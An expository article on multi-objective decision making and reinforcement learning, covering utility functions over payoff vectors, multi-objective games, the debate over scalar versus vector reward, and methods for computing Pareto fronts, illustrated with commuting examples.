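# Utility functions over vector payoffs: deciding and playing games with several objectives

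## Vector payoffs, utility functions and games: the basic concepts

Multi-objective decision theory deals with choices whose outcomes are measured on several scales. In ordinary decision theory, each outcome has one number, and the best choice has the highest number, or the highest average when chance is involved. With several objectives, each outcome has a list of numbers, and often neither of two lists is obviously better. The same difficulty arises in game theory, where each player's outcome also depends on what the others do. Much of the recent work comes from planning and reinforcement learning, the areas of computer science in which programs compute, or learn by trial and error, how to act over many steps.

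A journey to work is a common example. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu et al., 2021) lists travel time, cost, comfort and reliability among the things a traveller may weigh. Suppose a commuter cares only about speed and comfort, and scores each so that higher is better. A motorcycle gets 9 for speed and 1 for comfort, so its payoff vector is (9, 1). The train gets (6, 2), a coach with good seats (3, 3), and a crowded city bus (3, 2).

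The train is as comfortable as the bus and faster, so nobody who likes speed and comfort has a reason to take the bus. One vector Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good in every objective and better in at least one. The Pareto front is the set of attainable vectors that no attainable vector dominates, here those of the motorcycle, the train and the coach. Dominance does not rank these three, since each faster option is less comfortable.

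### Utility functions

A utility function u maps a payoff vector to one number that measures how good the vector is for the decision maker. Many authors call it a "scalarisation function". Dominance gives only a partial order, which leaves some pairs of vectors unranked. A utility function turns this into a total order, as *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) points out. The resulting order depends heavily on the function. The table applies a weighted sum, a product and a minimum to the commuter's options.

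| Option | (speed, comfort) | Weighted sum, ½ each | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle | (9, 1) | 5 | 9 | 1 |
| Train | (6, 2) | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| Coach | (3, 3) | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Bus | (3, 2) | 2.5 | 6 | 2 |

The weighted sum, u(x, y) = w₁x + w₂y, is the linear case. Its rate of exchange between objectives is fixed. With equal weights, one more point of speed makes up for one less point of comfort, however uncomfortable the ride already is. Changing the weights can change the winner. With 0.2 on speed and 0.8 on comfort, the coach wins with a score of 3, ahead of the train with 2.8 and the motorcycle with 2.6.

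The product, u(x, y) = xy, has no fixed rate of exchange between the objectives. An extra point of comfort is worth 9 to someone on the motorcycle and 3 to someone on the coach. Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2022), in *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games with Vectorial Payoffs*, use the product for a commuter who wants to be equally fast and comfortable. With the minimum, u(x, y) = min(x, y), only the worse objective counts. Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, use it to express fairness among objectives. The minimum is sensitive to units. If the commuter multiplies all the comfort scores by ten, the motorcycle becomes (9, 10) and has the highest minimum, but the ranking by product does not change.

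Most of the literature assumes that utility functions are increasing. In the strict version, given by Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2013) in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, a vector that dominates another has the higher utility. They regard this as a minimal requirement, since it only means that more of an objective is better when all else is equal. A weighted sum with positive weights meets it. The minimum of the payoffs meets only a weaker version, in which the dominating vector has at least as high a utility, as with the train and the bus, which both score 2. The product is strictly increasing when all payoffs are positive, but when they are negative, as they are when the objectives are costs, it can give the dominated vector the higher utility. For example, losing 20 and 10 gives a product of 200, while losing 10 and 10 gives 100.

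If u is strictly increasing, the best attainable vector always lies on the Pareto front. Röpke and colleagues don't assume that u is strictly increasing, because their proofs don't require it. Vamplew and colleagues propose a utility that decreases once a total passes a target, for an agent that should stop collecting when it has enough.

### Policies, chance and time

Most commutes involve more than one choice or an uncertain result. Suppose the train journey has two legs. The first, from home to an interchange, always earns (3, 1). At the interchange the commuter can take a tram or walk. The tram arrives on time with probability ¾, earning (4, 1), and gets stuck with probability ¼, earning (0, 1). The walk is pleasant but slow and earns (0, 2).

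A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, possibly at random. Its expected payoff vector is the probability-weighted average of the vectors it may produce, calculated separately for each objective. The tram's average is (3, 1), so the policy "always take the tram" has the expected vector (6, 2) for the whole trip. "Always walk" has (3, 3), and choosing between tram and walking by a fair coin toss at the interchange gives (4.5, 2.5).

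The standard model for such problems is the multi-objective Markov decision process. It consists of states (home, interchange, office on time, office late), actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Every step pays a reward vector, and a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, whatever happened before. In symbols, Hayes and colleagues write the process as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, γ, μ, **R**⟩:

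- S is the set of states and A the set of actions.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- γ is the discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1.
- μ is the probability distribution of the starting state.
- **R**(s, a, s′) is the reward vector for that step, with d ≥ 2 entries, one for each objective.

A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of choosing action a in state s. If **r**₁, **r**₂, **r**₃ and so on are the reward vectors that arrive step by step, the expected payoff vector of the policy is

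**V**(π) = E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + γ²**r**₃ + … | π, μ],

where E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. With γ = 0.9 the tram policy is worth (3, 1) + 0.9 × (3, 1) = (5.7, 1.9). The figures above left out discounting, as is usual for tasks that end after a few steps. With a single objective the reward vector shrinks to one number and the model is the ordinary Markov decision process, where any two expected payoffs are comparable.

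Choosing between policies requires a utility function and a rule for when to apply it, as Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) stress in *It's a matter of timescale*. Suppose a commuter's utility is the product of two payoffs, and she tosses a coin each morning to choose between motorcycle and coach. Her average payoff is (6, 2), which has a utility of 12, but her utility is 9 every day, so her average utility is also 9. If the utility function is linear, the order of averaging and applying it makes no difference.

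### Games, first with numbers and then with vectors

In a normal-form game, each player acts once, without seeing the others' choices, and the combination of actions determines every player's payoff. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2019) uses a game between two commuters, X and Y, as its motivating example. They travel from the same place to the same destination, each by taxi or train, and share the fare if both choose the taxi. The first version of the game, below, gives each payoff as a single number. All the payoffs are negative because travel is a burden, and X's payoff comes first in each cell.

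| | Y: taxi | Y: train |
|---|---|---|
| **X: taxi** | −15, −15 | −25, −20 |
| **X: train** | −20, −25 | −20, −20 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. If Y takes the taxi, X's best response is to take the taxi too (−15 rather than −20). If Y takes the train, X's best response is the train (−20 rather than −25). A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which everyone plays a best response, so no player gains by changing only their own strategy. This game has two equilibria in which both players pick a definite action. In one they both take the taxi, and in the other they both take the train.

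The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both players use mixed strategies. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, and its expected payoff is the average over all combinations of actions, each weighted by the product of the players' probabilities. If Y takes the taxi with probability ½, X expects ½ × (−15) + ½ × (−25) = −20 from the taxi and −20 from the train, so X has no reason to leave a fifty-fifty mix. The same holds for Y. John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. When players have non-linear utility functions over vectors, such a game may not have an equilibrium.

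The single numbers hide two objectives. A taxi ride costs 20, or 10 each when shared, and takes 10 units of time; the train costs 5 and takes 30. With vectors of the form (cost, time) in the cells, the result is a multi-objective normal-form game:

| | Y: taxi | Y: train |
|---|---|---|
| **X: taxi** | (−10, −10); (−10, −10) | (−20, −10); (−5, −30) |
| **X: train** | (−5, −30); (−20, −10) | (−5, −30); (−5, −30) |

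A payoff function **p**ᵢ now maps each combination of actions to a vector of d ≥ 2 numbers for player i. Applying each player's utility function to every vector in the table gives an ordinary game, called the trade-off game. The first table is the trade-off game for two players who value a unit of time at half a unit of money. For example, one entry is −10 − ½ × 10 = −15.

Other utility functions produce different games from the same vectors. Suppose both players value a unit of time at w units of money. Whatever the other does, each player does better to take the train if w is below 0.25 and the taxi if w is above 0.75. They face the coordination problem of the first table only when w is between these values. The players may also have different values of w. If X has w = 1 and Y has w = ½, X takes the taxi whatever Y does, and Y does best to join X.

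Without utility functions, payoff vectors can still be compared by dominance. A combination of strategies is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium if no player, by changing only their own strategy, can reach an expected payoff vector that dominates their current one. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2025) extends the concept from one-shot games to games played over many steps. In the commuting game, X can save time only by paying more, whatever Y does. No change of strategy therefore leads to a dominating payoff vector, so every combination of strategies, pure or mixed, is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium.

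### The shapes of utility functions

Several results about games and planning depend on how a utility function treats blends. A blend of two vectors **x** and **y** is λ**x** + (1 − λ)**y**, with λ between 0 and 1. For example, an even blend of (2, 0) and (0, 2) is (1, 1).

A utility function over two objectives, such as speed and comfort, can be drawn as a surface whose height is the utility. The function is concave, like a dome, if a straight line between any two points on the surface never passes above it: u(λ**x** + (1 − λ)**y**) ≥ λu(**x**) + (1 − λ)u(**y**) for all payoff vectors **x** and **y** and every λ between 0 and 1. It is convex, like a bowl, if the line never passes below the surface, in which case the inequality is reversed.

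Quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity are weaker than concavity and convexity. If u is quasiconcave, a blend of **x** and **y** has at least the utility of the worse of the two, so u(λ**x** + (1 − λ)**y**) ≥ min{u(**x**), u(**y**)} for 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1. If u is quasiconvex, the blend's utility is at most max{u(**x**), u(**y**)}. Every concave function is quasiconcave and every convex function is quasiconvex; University of Toronto's *3.4 Quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity* contains a short proof. In the concave case, the blend's utility is at least the weighted average of u(**x**) and u(**y**), which is at least the smaller of the two, and the convex case is similar with the inequalities reversed.

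Quasiconcavity corresponds to a taste for balance. Under the product, (2, 0) and (0, 2) are each worth 0, while their even blend, (1, 1), is worth 1. Röpke and colleagues describe such a player as one who favours an average return over the objectives to an extreme return on just one, and economists regard these preferences as well behaved. Quasiconvexity corresponds to a taste for extremes. Under the sum of squares, x² + y², (2, 0) and (0, 2) are worth 4 each and the blend only 2, so a commuter with this utility function would rather have all speed or all comfort than some of both. A weighted sum is both quasiconcave and quasiconvex, so any blend of two equally good vectors is exactly as good as either one.

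Quasiconcavity and quasiconvexity depend only on how a function ranks vectors, while concavity and convexity also depend on the size of the differences in utility. For example, the product of two positive payoffs is quasiconcave but not concave. The vectors (1, 1) and (3, 3) have utilities 1 and 9, which average 5, but their midpoint (2, 2) has utility only 4. Taking the square root of the product makes it concave without changing the ranking. The size of the differences matters when a player averages utilities over chance events, because a player with a concave function never prefers a gamble between two vectors to getting their probability-weighted average for certain.

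### Three positions

There are three main views on what to do with payoff vectors. The first is to reduce them to a single number at the start and then use ordinary methods. Its best-known statement is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal captures all that people mean by goals and purposes. The second, the axiomatic approach, defines the solution as the Pareto front, which is computed first so that the user can pick from it. The third, the utility-based approach, uses whatever is known about the user's utility function to determine what counts as a solution. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this approach as more prevalent than the axiomatic one. Its solution may be one policy or a coverage set, which is a set of policies that contains a best one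 for every utility function the user might have. The disagreement is about when to apply the function, how much harder a non-linear one makes planning, whether games between players with such functions have equilibria, and what anyone can conclude while the function is still unknown.

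## The case for reducing everything to one number first

A commuter who chooses between the motorcycle, the train and the coach also decides, knowingly or not, how much speed is worth how much comfort. Those who favour scalarising (reducing the objectives to one number) before planning argue that she may as well decide this at the start. A planner that works with one number can use standard optimisation methods, and it spends no time on options she would never take. The argument rests on a theorem about choice under risk that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947.

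### What the expected-utility axioms guarantee

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. It places four conditions on a person's preferences, which Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain with apples, bananas and chocolate:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is a judgement, unlike having no view at all.
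- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana keeps that preference when each comes only on heads, with chocolate on tails in both cases, however the coin is weighted.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

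If and only if the preferences meet these conditions, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

The axioms don't require outcomes to be numbers, so an outcome can be a vector of speed and comfort. Suppose the commuter likes the train best and the bus least. We give the train a utility of 1 and the bus 0, then ask her what probability of getting the train, with the bus otherwise, would be as good as getting the coach for certain. If she answers 0.7, and 0.5 to the same question about the motorcycle, those are the two rides' utilities, and the axioms determine all her choices among lotteries over the four rides. For example, she must prefer an even chance of the train or the motorcycle, which has an expected utility of 0.75, to the coach.

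Someone who accepts the axioms no longer needs the vectors once u is known, because two vectors with the same utility are interchangeable in every lottery. In a one-shot game, applying u to each payoff vector turns the table of vectors into the trade-off game. The theorem doesn't require u to be a weighted sum or to have any other particular form. Its most disputed premise is independence, which a person violates if she judges some lotteries by their average payoffs.

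### Building the function from its parts

Asking a person about every vector soon becomes infeasible, because ten objectives with five levels each give almost ten million vectors. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out multi-attribute utility theory in a 1976 book. It replaces these questions with one function for each objective and a few constants, and it works when the person's preferences have a certain structure.

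Two objectives are preferentially independent of the rest if the trade-offs between them, among sure outcomes, don't depend on the levels of the rest. Cost and time fit this description for a commuter who would pay two euros to save ten minutes whether her seat is good or bad. Utility independence concerns risk. An objective is utility independent of the others if preferences among lotteries over that objective alone don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed. For example, the commuter might prefer a certain 30-minute trip to an even chance of 15 or 50 minutes, whichever seat she has. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* introduced utility independence, and also discusses the resulting formulas as approximations for cases where it fails.

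Keeney (1974), in *Multiplicative Utility Functions*, gave conditions under which only two forms of u are possible. For three or more objectives, it is enough that one of them is utility independent of the others and that each pair containing it is preferentially independent of the rest. The function is then either additive,

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + kₙuₙ,

or multiplicative,

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁)(1 + Kk₂u₂) … (1 + Kkₙuₙ).

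Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of objective i to 1 at the best. The scaling constant kᵢ is the utility of having objective i at its best and all others at their worst. A decision maker can realistically judge the assumptions, because there are as many of them as there are objectives, and each concerns either a trade-off between two objectives or lotteries over one. *Multiplicative Utility Functions* ends with an application to six objectives in the development of Mexico City's airport.

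With two objectives, the multiplicative form follows if each is utility independent of the other. Suppose speed and comfort both have a scaling constant of 0.4. When both are at their best, every utility in the formula is 1, so 1 + K = (1 + 0.4K)². Multiplying out leaves 0.2K = 0.16K², and the non-zero solution is K = 1.25. The function is therefore

u = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂.

A ride with the best speed and the best comfort is written (1, 1). A coin toss between (1, 1) and (0, 0) has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. A toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) has an expected utility of 0.4, since either result has utility 0.4. This commuter would therefore rather gamble on both or neither than be sure of exactly one. Any additive function would rate the tosses equally, because both offer an even chance of the best speed and an even chance of the best comfort. Here the first toss rates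 0.1 higher because the objectives complement each other, with comfort adding 0.4 to a slow ride and 0.6 to a fast one.

Constants that add up to more than 1 represent the opposite attitude. With 0.6 for each objective, K is about −0.56 and u = 0.6u₁ + 0.6u₂ − 0.2u₁u₂. The first toss is still worth 0.5, but the second is worth 0.6 because a good result on one objective partly substitutes for a good result on the other. If the constants add up to 1, the function is additive.

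The constants come from interviews. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) describes how Woodward-Clyde Consultants, an engineering firm, obtained a utility function over ten objectives. Keeney first questioned Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firm's affiliates. One objective was retained earnings, which ranged from 0 to 8% of fees. Nair was indifferent between 2% for certain and an even chance of 0 or 8%, which gives 2% a utility of 0.5. He was also indifferent between 4% for certain and an even chance of 2 or 8%, so 4% has a utility of 0.75. If these answers are consistent, 4% should be as good as a 75% chance of 8% and a 25% chance of 0, and Nair agreed that it was.

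The next questions compared pairs of objectives. Nair judged retained earnings of 3% with the worst retirement plan to be as good as no retained earnings with the best retirement plan. Since 3% had a utility of 0.66, the constant for the retirement plan had to be 0.66 times the one for retained earnings. One more lottery fixed the absolute sizes of the constants. Nair compared having the best level of retained earnings and all else at its worst with a lottery that gave a chance p of having everything at its best, and otherwise everything at its worst. Nair was indifferent at p = 0.67, so the constant for retained earnings was 0.67 and the one for the retirement plan was about 0.44.

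The ten constants added up to 4.505, which made the function multiplicative, with strong substitution between objectives. This agreed with the planning committee's feeling that high retained earnings would let the firm take care of its other objectives. The independence conditions didn't hold when the committee considered separate pay objectives for three groups of staff. The value of a raise for one group depended on what the others received, because committee members cared about equity, so they went back to a single objective for pay.

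### Reward as the single number

In reinforcement learning, the single number is a reward that arrives at each step. Roijers and colleagues point out that, for a problem with several objectives, Sutton's reward hypothesis presupposes two steps. The designer must choose a utility function, and must then construct an ordinary Markov decision process in which the expected sum of rewards equals the utility of each policy. For a linear function with weights **w**, the second step is easy:

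**w** · E[**r**₁ + γ**r**₂ + …] = E[**w** · **r**₁ + γ(**w** · **r**₂) + …].

A mining company that knows mineral prices can use them to convert every load to its value in money, then plan to maximize revenue. Standard algorithms then apply, and some optimal policy needs neither randomness nor memory of earlier steps.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) defend the larger claim that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel that tries only to avoid hunger needs perception to identify nuts, memory to find them again and some social skill to mislead thieves. Their main evidence from machines is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It learned to balance attack with defence, and influence with territory, though nobody gave it separate objectives for these.

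Silver and colleagues think a single scalar reward can handle several objectives, because it can represent a weighted combination of them. It can also represent an aversion to risk, and people can supply it through ratings when a goal is too vague to write down. They regard multi-objective learning as a specialised problem whose solutions usually don't generalise, whereas a solution to the general problem of maximising reward would also cover the special cases.

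In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that scalar reward is the special case and vector reward the general one, since a scalar is a vector with one entry. They also argue that weighted sums can't find every solution a person may want. Suppose the train is slower than before and scores (5, 2), while the motorcycle scores (9, 1) and the coach (3, 3). The train beats the motorcycle only if the weight on speed is below 0.2, and beats the coach only if that weight is above ⅓, so no weights make it the winner. Yet it is on the Pareto front and has the highest product. This is a serious objection to using weighted sums by default, but it doesn't affect the expected-utility argument, which allows the product or the multiplicative form as well as the sum.

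Lexicographic preferences are harder to accommodate. A commuter with such preferences might always choose the most comfortable ride and use speed only to break ties. Vamplew and colleagues note that no scalar can represent this ordering in general, but a lemma in *VSPO* (2026) shows that a weighted sum can pick the same winner from a finite list of options. With the original four rides, the sum selects the coach whenever comfort has more than three times the weight of speed. The weight needed depends on the list, however. At a ratio of 4, a new ride with (9, 2.9) would beat the coach despite being less comfortable. Defenders of expected utility can answer that such preferences violate continuity. The commuter prefers (9, 3) to the coach, but would refuse to exchange the coach for it if there were any chance of getting the motorcycle instead.

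Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have many drives, and the brain weighs them differently depending on hunger or thirst. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) rejects the inference from many drives to vector rewards, even though it criticises the reward hypothesis. If hunger is part of the state, one reward function can value food more when the animal is hungry. Constraints such as a limit on average risk are harder to capture with a single reward function, because the best policy may have to randomise.

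Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly which goals a scalar reward can express. They treat a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, the records of everything an agent observes and does. The four axioms already guarantee a reward, namely the change in utility that each new step brings. But that reward may depend on the whole history. Most algorithms need a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, and this requires a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Under this axiom, putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, whatever the two histories are. Together the five axioms are necessary and sufficient for a reward r and a discount γ with

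u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h. The theorem also has a formal version in the proof checker Lean.

A utility equal to the product of the two total payoffs violates the fifth axiom. Histories with totals of (4, 1) and (2, 2) both have utility 4. If a step that earns (1, 0) comes first, the totals become (5, 1) and (3, 2), with utilities 5 and 6. No r and γ for that step can turn equal utilities into different ones. A commuter who maximises the average product of her totals therefore satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but no Markov reward represents her preferences unless the state also records what she has earned so far.

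*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In one example, an agent passes through two states and should take action A in one and action B in the other, in either order. For A then B to beat A then A, B must earn more than A in the second state, but for B then A to beat B then B, it must earn less. Including the previous action in the state removes the conflict.

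Vector rewards can express more tasks than scalar ones, but Bowling and colleagues reply that the extra tasks violate at least one of the axioms. Constrained goals, for example, can violate both independence and continuity. The strength of this reply depends on whether rationality requires the axioms. The theorem also assumes that preferring one policy to another means that, from some time onwards, one always prefers the outcomes it has produced. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) describes this definition as natural but only one of several.

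### Unknown weights, lost explanations and tuning by trial

Even someone who accepts all the axioms may not know the weights when planning has to start. Roijers and colleagues imagine a transport system that trades travel time against pollution, where the price of pollution credits changes daily and a new plan takes too long to compute every day. A defender of scalar reward can include the price in the state, but this makes the planning problem larger. If the weights will stay unknown until after the choice, a person with linear utility can use the average weights. Suppose the commuter's weight on speed is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. At the average weight of 0.5, the motorcycle is best, with an expected utility of 5. If she learns the weight before she leaves, she can take the coach at 0.2 and the motorcycle at 0.8, which raises her expected utility to 5.2, or 0.2 more than if she commits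 to one plan early.

Sometimes nobody can state the weights, for instance when a new railway line would spoil a beautiful view. Defenders of a single number reply that even beauty has a price, which shows in the lower value of houses that lose the view. Roijers and colleagues accept this in principle, but object that people find it harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose among actual alternatives. Keeney's interviews give some support to this objection. The firm had once set the ideal average level of training at 2.25, counting a bachelor's degree as 1, a master's as 2 and a doctorate as 3. Using a table of the staff mixes that each average implied, Nair lowered the figure to 2.1. If a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, an average of 2.25 would have required at least half to have doctorates. Defenders can answer that careful elicitation exposed the mistake,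 and some later methods keep questioning the user during planning.

A second complaint is that a single number explains little. According to Vamplew and colleagues, a scalar agent can report only that its action maximised its reward, while a multi-objective agent can report which trade-off it made and what would have resulted from a different one. But the separate parts of a multi-attribute utility function can still be inspected. Woodward-Clyde used its function mainly to help its officers discuss their disagreements, and didn't intend the board to follow it blindly. This reply works if the designer stores the payoff vectors along with the total. A learner that receives only the total can't recover the vectors, so it has little information for adapting if priorities change.

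Many designers guess the weights, train a program, dislike what it does and guess again. Vamplew and colleagues argue that people shouldn't be expected to specify rewards correctly on the first try, and that the engineers who set them often won't bear the consequences. Another problem with tuning by trial is that the designer judges each result by an unwritten standard, and if that standard favours something like the slower train, no weights will produce it.

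Advocates of multi-attribute utility also reject guessing weights. Keeney faulted the firm's earlier weights partly because the committee had assigned them without considering the range of each objective. If all the available rides score between 8 and 9 for speed, the difference between the slowest and the fastest matters little, however much the commuter cares about speed. Answers to indifference questions take this range into account.

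Designers can also examine a weight before they train anything with it. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) does this for search agents, programs that look up documents to answer questions. The reward is a score for the answer plus 0.25 times a score for progress in finding the right documents. Both scores are between 0 and 1, so a perfect answer always outranks a worthless one. To choose the weight without using evaluation results, the researchers applied several candidates to saved runs, 3,840 of them in the main sample, and counted how often each one reversed the ranking by answer score. The weight of 0.25 still allows some reversals. For example, an answer score of 0.5 with full progress gets 0.75 and beats a score of 0.6 with none. Whether that ranking is right depends on how much the designer values progress in retrieval, which the saved runs don't measure.

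## The case for computing the Pareto front first

Under the axiomatic approach, a planner computes the whole Pareto front and people choose from it afterwards, so nobody has to settle on a weight before planning starts. *MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) describes the approach's only assumption, that utility increases with each objective, as minimal.

If every user's utility function is strictly increasing, the Pareto front contains each user's best option. Without more information about the users, a planner can't safely leave out any vector on the front, because some increasing utility function ranks that vector first.

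The approach is most attractive when several people have to agree. Members of a committee or a legislature may never settle on common weights, but they can all agree to drop a dominated option, because replacing it with the one that dominates it leaves none of them worse off. They can then use the figures for the remaining options to bargain. For example, two commuters who share a vehicle can see that switching from the motorcycle to the train loses three points of speed and gains one of comfort.

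People may also form preferences only after training. Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026), in *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, give the example of a walking robot whose owners want more stability only after watching it run at top speed. If they have already computed a front, they can switch to another policy without new training. Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, note that users can easily pick out the policies on a front that meet a safety limit.

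### How a planner builds a front

Ordinary planning works backwards from the last step. The value of a state is the highest total, over all actions, of the immediate reward and the value of what follows. With vectors there is often no single highest total, so the planner keeps a set of vectors for each state:

1. When no steps remain, the set for every state contains only the zero vector.
2. For each action, the planner picks one vector from the set of each possible next state, discounts it, adds the reward for getting there and averages the results by probability. It does this for every combination of picks.
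3. It pools the vectors from all actions and deletes the dominated ones.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with one more step to go, until it has covered the whole horizon.

In symbols, the set for state s with t steps to go is

V_t(s) = ND ⋃ₐ { Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) [**R**(s, a, s′) + γ**v**_s′] : **v**_s′ ∈ V_t−1(s′) },

where ND means "delete the dominated vectors".

In the train journey with a change, without discounting, the tram from the interchange averages (3, 1) and the walk earns (0, 2), so the planner keeps both. The first leg adds (3, 1) to each, which gives (6, 2) and (3, 3) from home. If the motorcycle and the bus also leave from home, they add (9, 1) and (3, 2) to the pool, and the planner deletes the bus. The planner also records that (6, 2) came from the tram, so that a commuter who chooses it knows what to do at the interchange.

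Deleting dominated vectors early is safe because probabilities and discount factors are never negative, so replacing a later vector with one that dominates it can't lower the total in any objective. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) uses a similar recursion for problems with several possible environments, pruning the set at each depth before building the next.

But pruning doesn't always help. Suppose there is one state, with two actions that pay (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a discount factor of ½. Over three steps the rewards count for 1, ½ and ¼, so the eight possible sequences of actions produce eight different vectors, from (1.75, 0) to (0, 1.75). The two entries always add up to 1.75, so no vector dominates another. Each further step doubles the set, to 1,048,576 vectors after 20 steps. If an action can lead at random to any of three states with ten vectors each,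 the planner also has to form 1,000 combinations for that action alone. White proposed this kind of planning for endless problems in 1982 and argued that a moderate number of steps is enough for an acceptable approximation, but Roijers and colleagues consider his method feasible only for small problems.

*Split the Differences, Pool the Rest* (2026) describes how a planner that knows all the rewards and probabilities can also move along the front from one policy to the next. The planner uses a weighted sum to find a first policy, changes that policy's action in one state, and checks that the new policy and all its mixtures with the old one are still on the front. Changing one state at a time is enough because neighbouring vectors always have policies that differ in at most one state.

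### A point that no weights select

Running an ordinary planner many times with different weights and collecting the results can miss part of the front, as happened with the slower train. In a more symmetrical example, the options are A = (10, 0), B = (4, 4) and C = (0, 10). If the first objective has weight w and the second 1 − w, A scores 10w, C scores 10(1 − w) and B always scores 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least ½, so the better of A and C scores at least 5 and B never scores highest.

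But nothing dominates B, and it is the best of the three for someone whose utility is the minimum of the two payoffs. B gives that person a utility of 4, while the others give 0. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner in a similar position, choosing between two sites that each have plenty of one mineral and a third that has smaller amounts of both. The owner prefers the third because it partly satisfies clients with different interests.

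On a graph, B lies in a dent in the front, below the straight line from A to C. A coin toss between A and C would give an average payoff of (5, 5), but randomising is sometimes unacceptable, for example when a policy decides how to treat a patient. Dents therefore matter most when policies must be deterministic.

Chebyshev scalarisation can reach such points. It starts from an ideal point **z**, which combines the best attainable value of each objective, here (10, 10). It then selects the vector **v** with the smallest value of

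max_i wᵢ(zᵢ − vᵢ),

the largest weighted shortfall from the ideal. A falls short by 0 and 10, B by 6 and 6, and C by 10 and 0. With weights of ½ the largest weighted shortfalls are 5, 3 and 5, so B wins. It wins whenever the first weight is between 0.375 and 0.625, while A wins above that range and C below it.

The method can reach every vector on the front, whatever the front's shape. Suppose **z** lies slightly beyond the best values, so that every shortfall is positive. For any vector **v*** on the front, the weights wᵢ = 1/(zᵢ − vᵢ*) make all its weighted shortfalls equal 1. Another vector's largest weighted shortfall can be 1 or less only if that vector is at least as good as **v*** in every objective. Such a vector must equal **v***, because nothing dominates a vector on the front.

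With equal weights, (4, 4) and (4, 6) tie because they have the same largest shortfall from (10, 10), even though (4, 6) dominates (4, 4). The augmented version of the formula breaks the tie in favor of (4, 6) by adding a small multiple of the sum of the weighted shortfalls.

The maximum also causes trouble for programs that learn by small adjustments, because only the objective furthest behind affects each adjustment, and which objective that is can change abruptly. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation. Too much smoothing turns it back into a weighted sum, which would lose points like B, so the program smooths more when the objectives' adjustments to the policy conflict and less when they don't.

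### Searching for the front piece by piece

*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete search, called Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), out of Chebyshev problems. In the example with A, B and C, IPRO first maximises each objective separately, which yields A and C and confines everything else to the square between (0, 0) and (10, 10). It then looks for a policy that beats the corner (0, 0) in both objectives. It does this by maximising the smallest weighted gain over that corner, and finds B.

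The search returns only vectors that no policy can beat in both objectives. Any missing part of the front must therefore lie in one of two rectangles, one from (4, 0) to (10, 4) and the other from (0, 4) to (4, 10). Two more searches find nothing there, so the front is complete. At every stage, IPRO has an upper bound on how far any missing vector can be, in any objective, from the nearest one it has found. Here the bound drops from 10 to 4 when IPRO finds B, and to 0 after the last two searches.

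The number of searches grows quickly with the number of objectives. If each objective's range is k times the permitted error, IPRO needs at most kᵈ − (k − 1)ᵈ searches for d objectives. With k = 10, the limit is 19 searches for two objectives, 271 for three and 3,439 for four. The guarantee also assumes that a search never overlooks an existing policy. Learning programs can't ensure this, so IPRO corrects its record when a later result shows that it was wrong.

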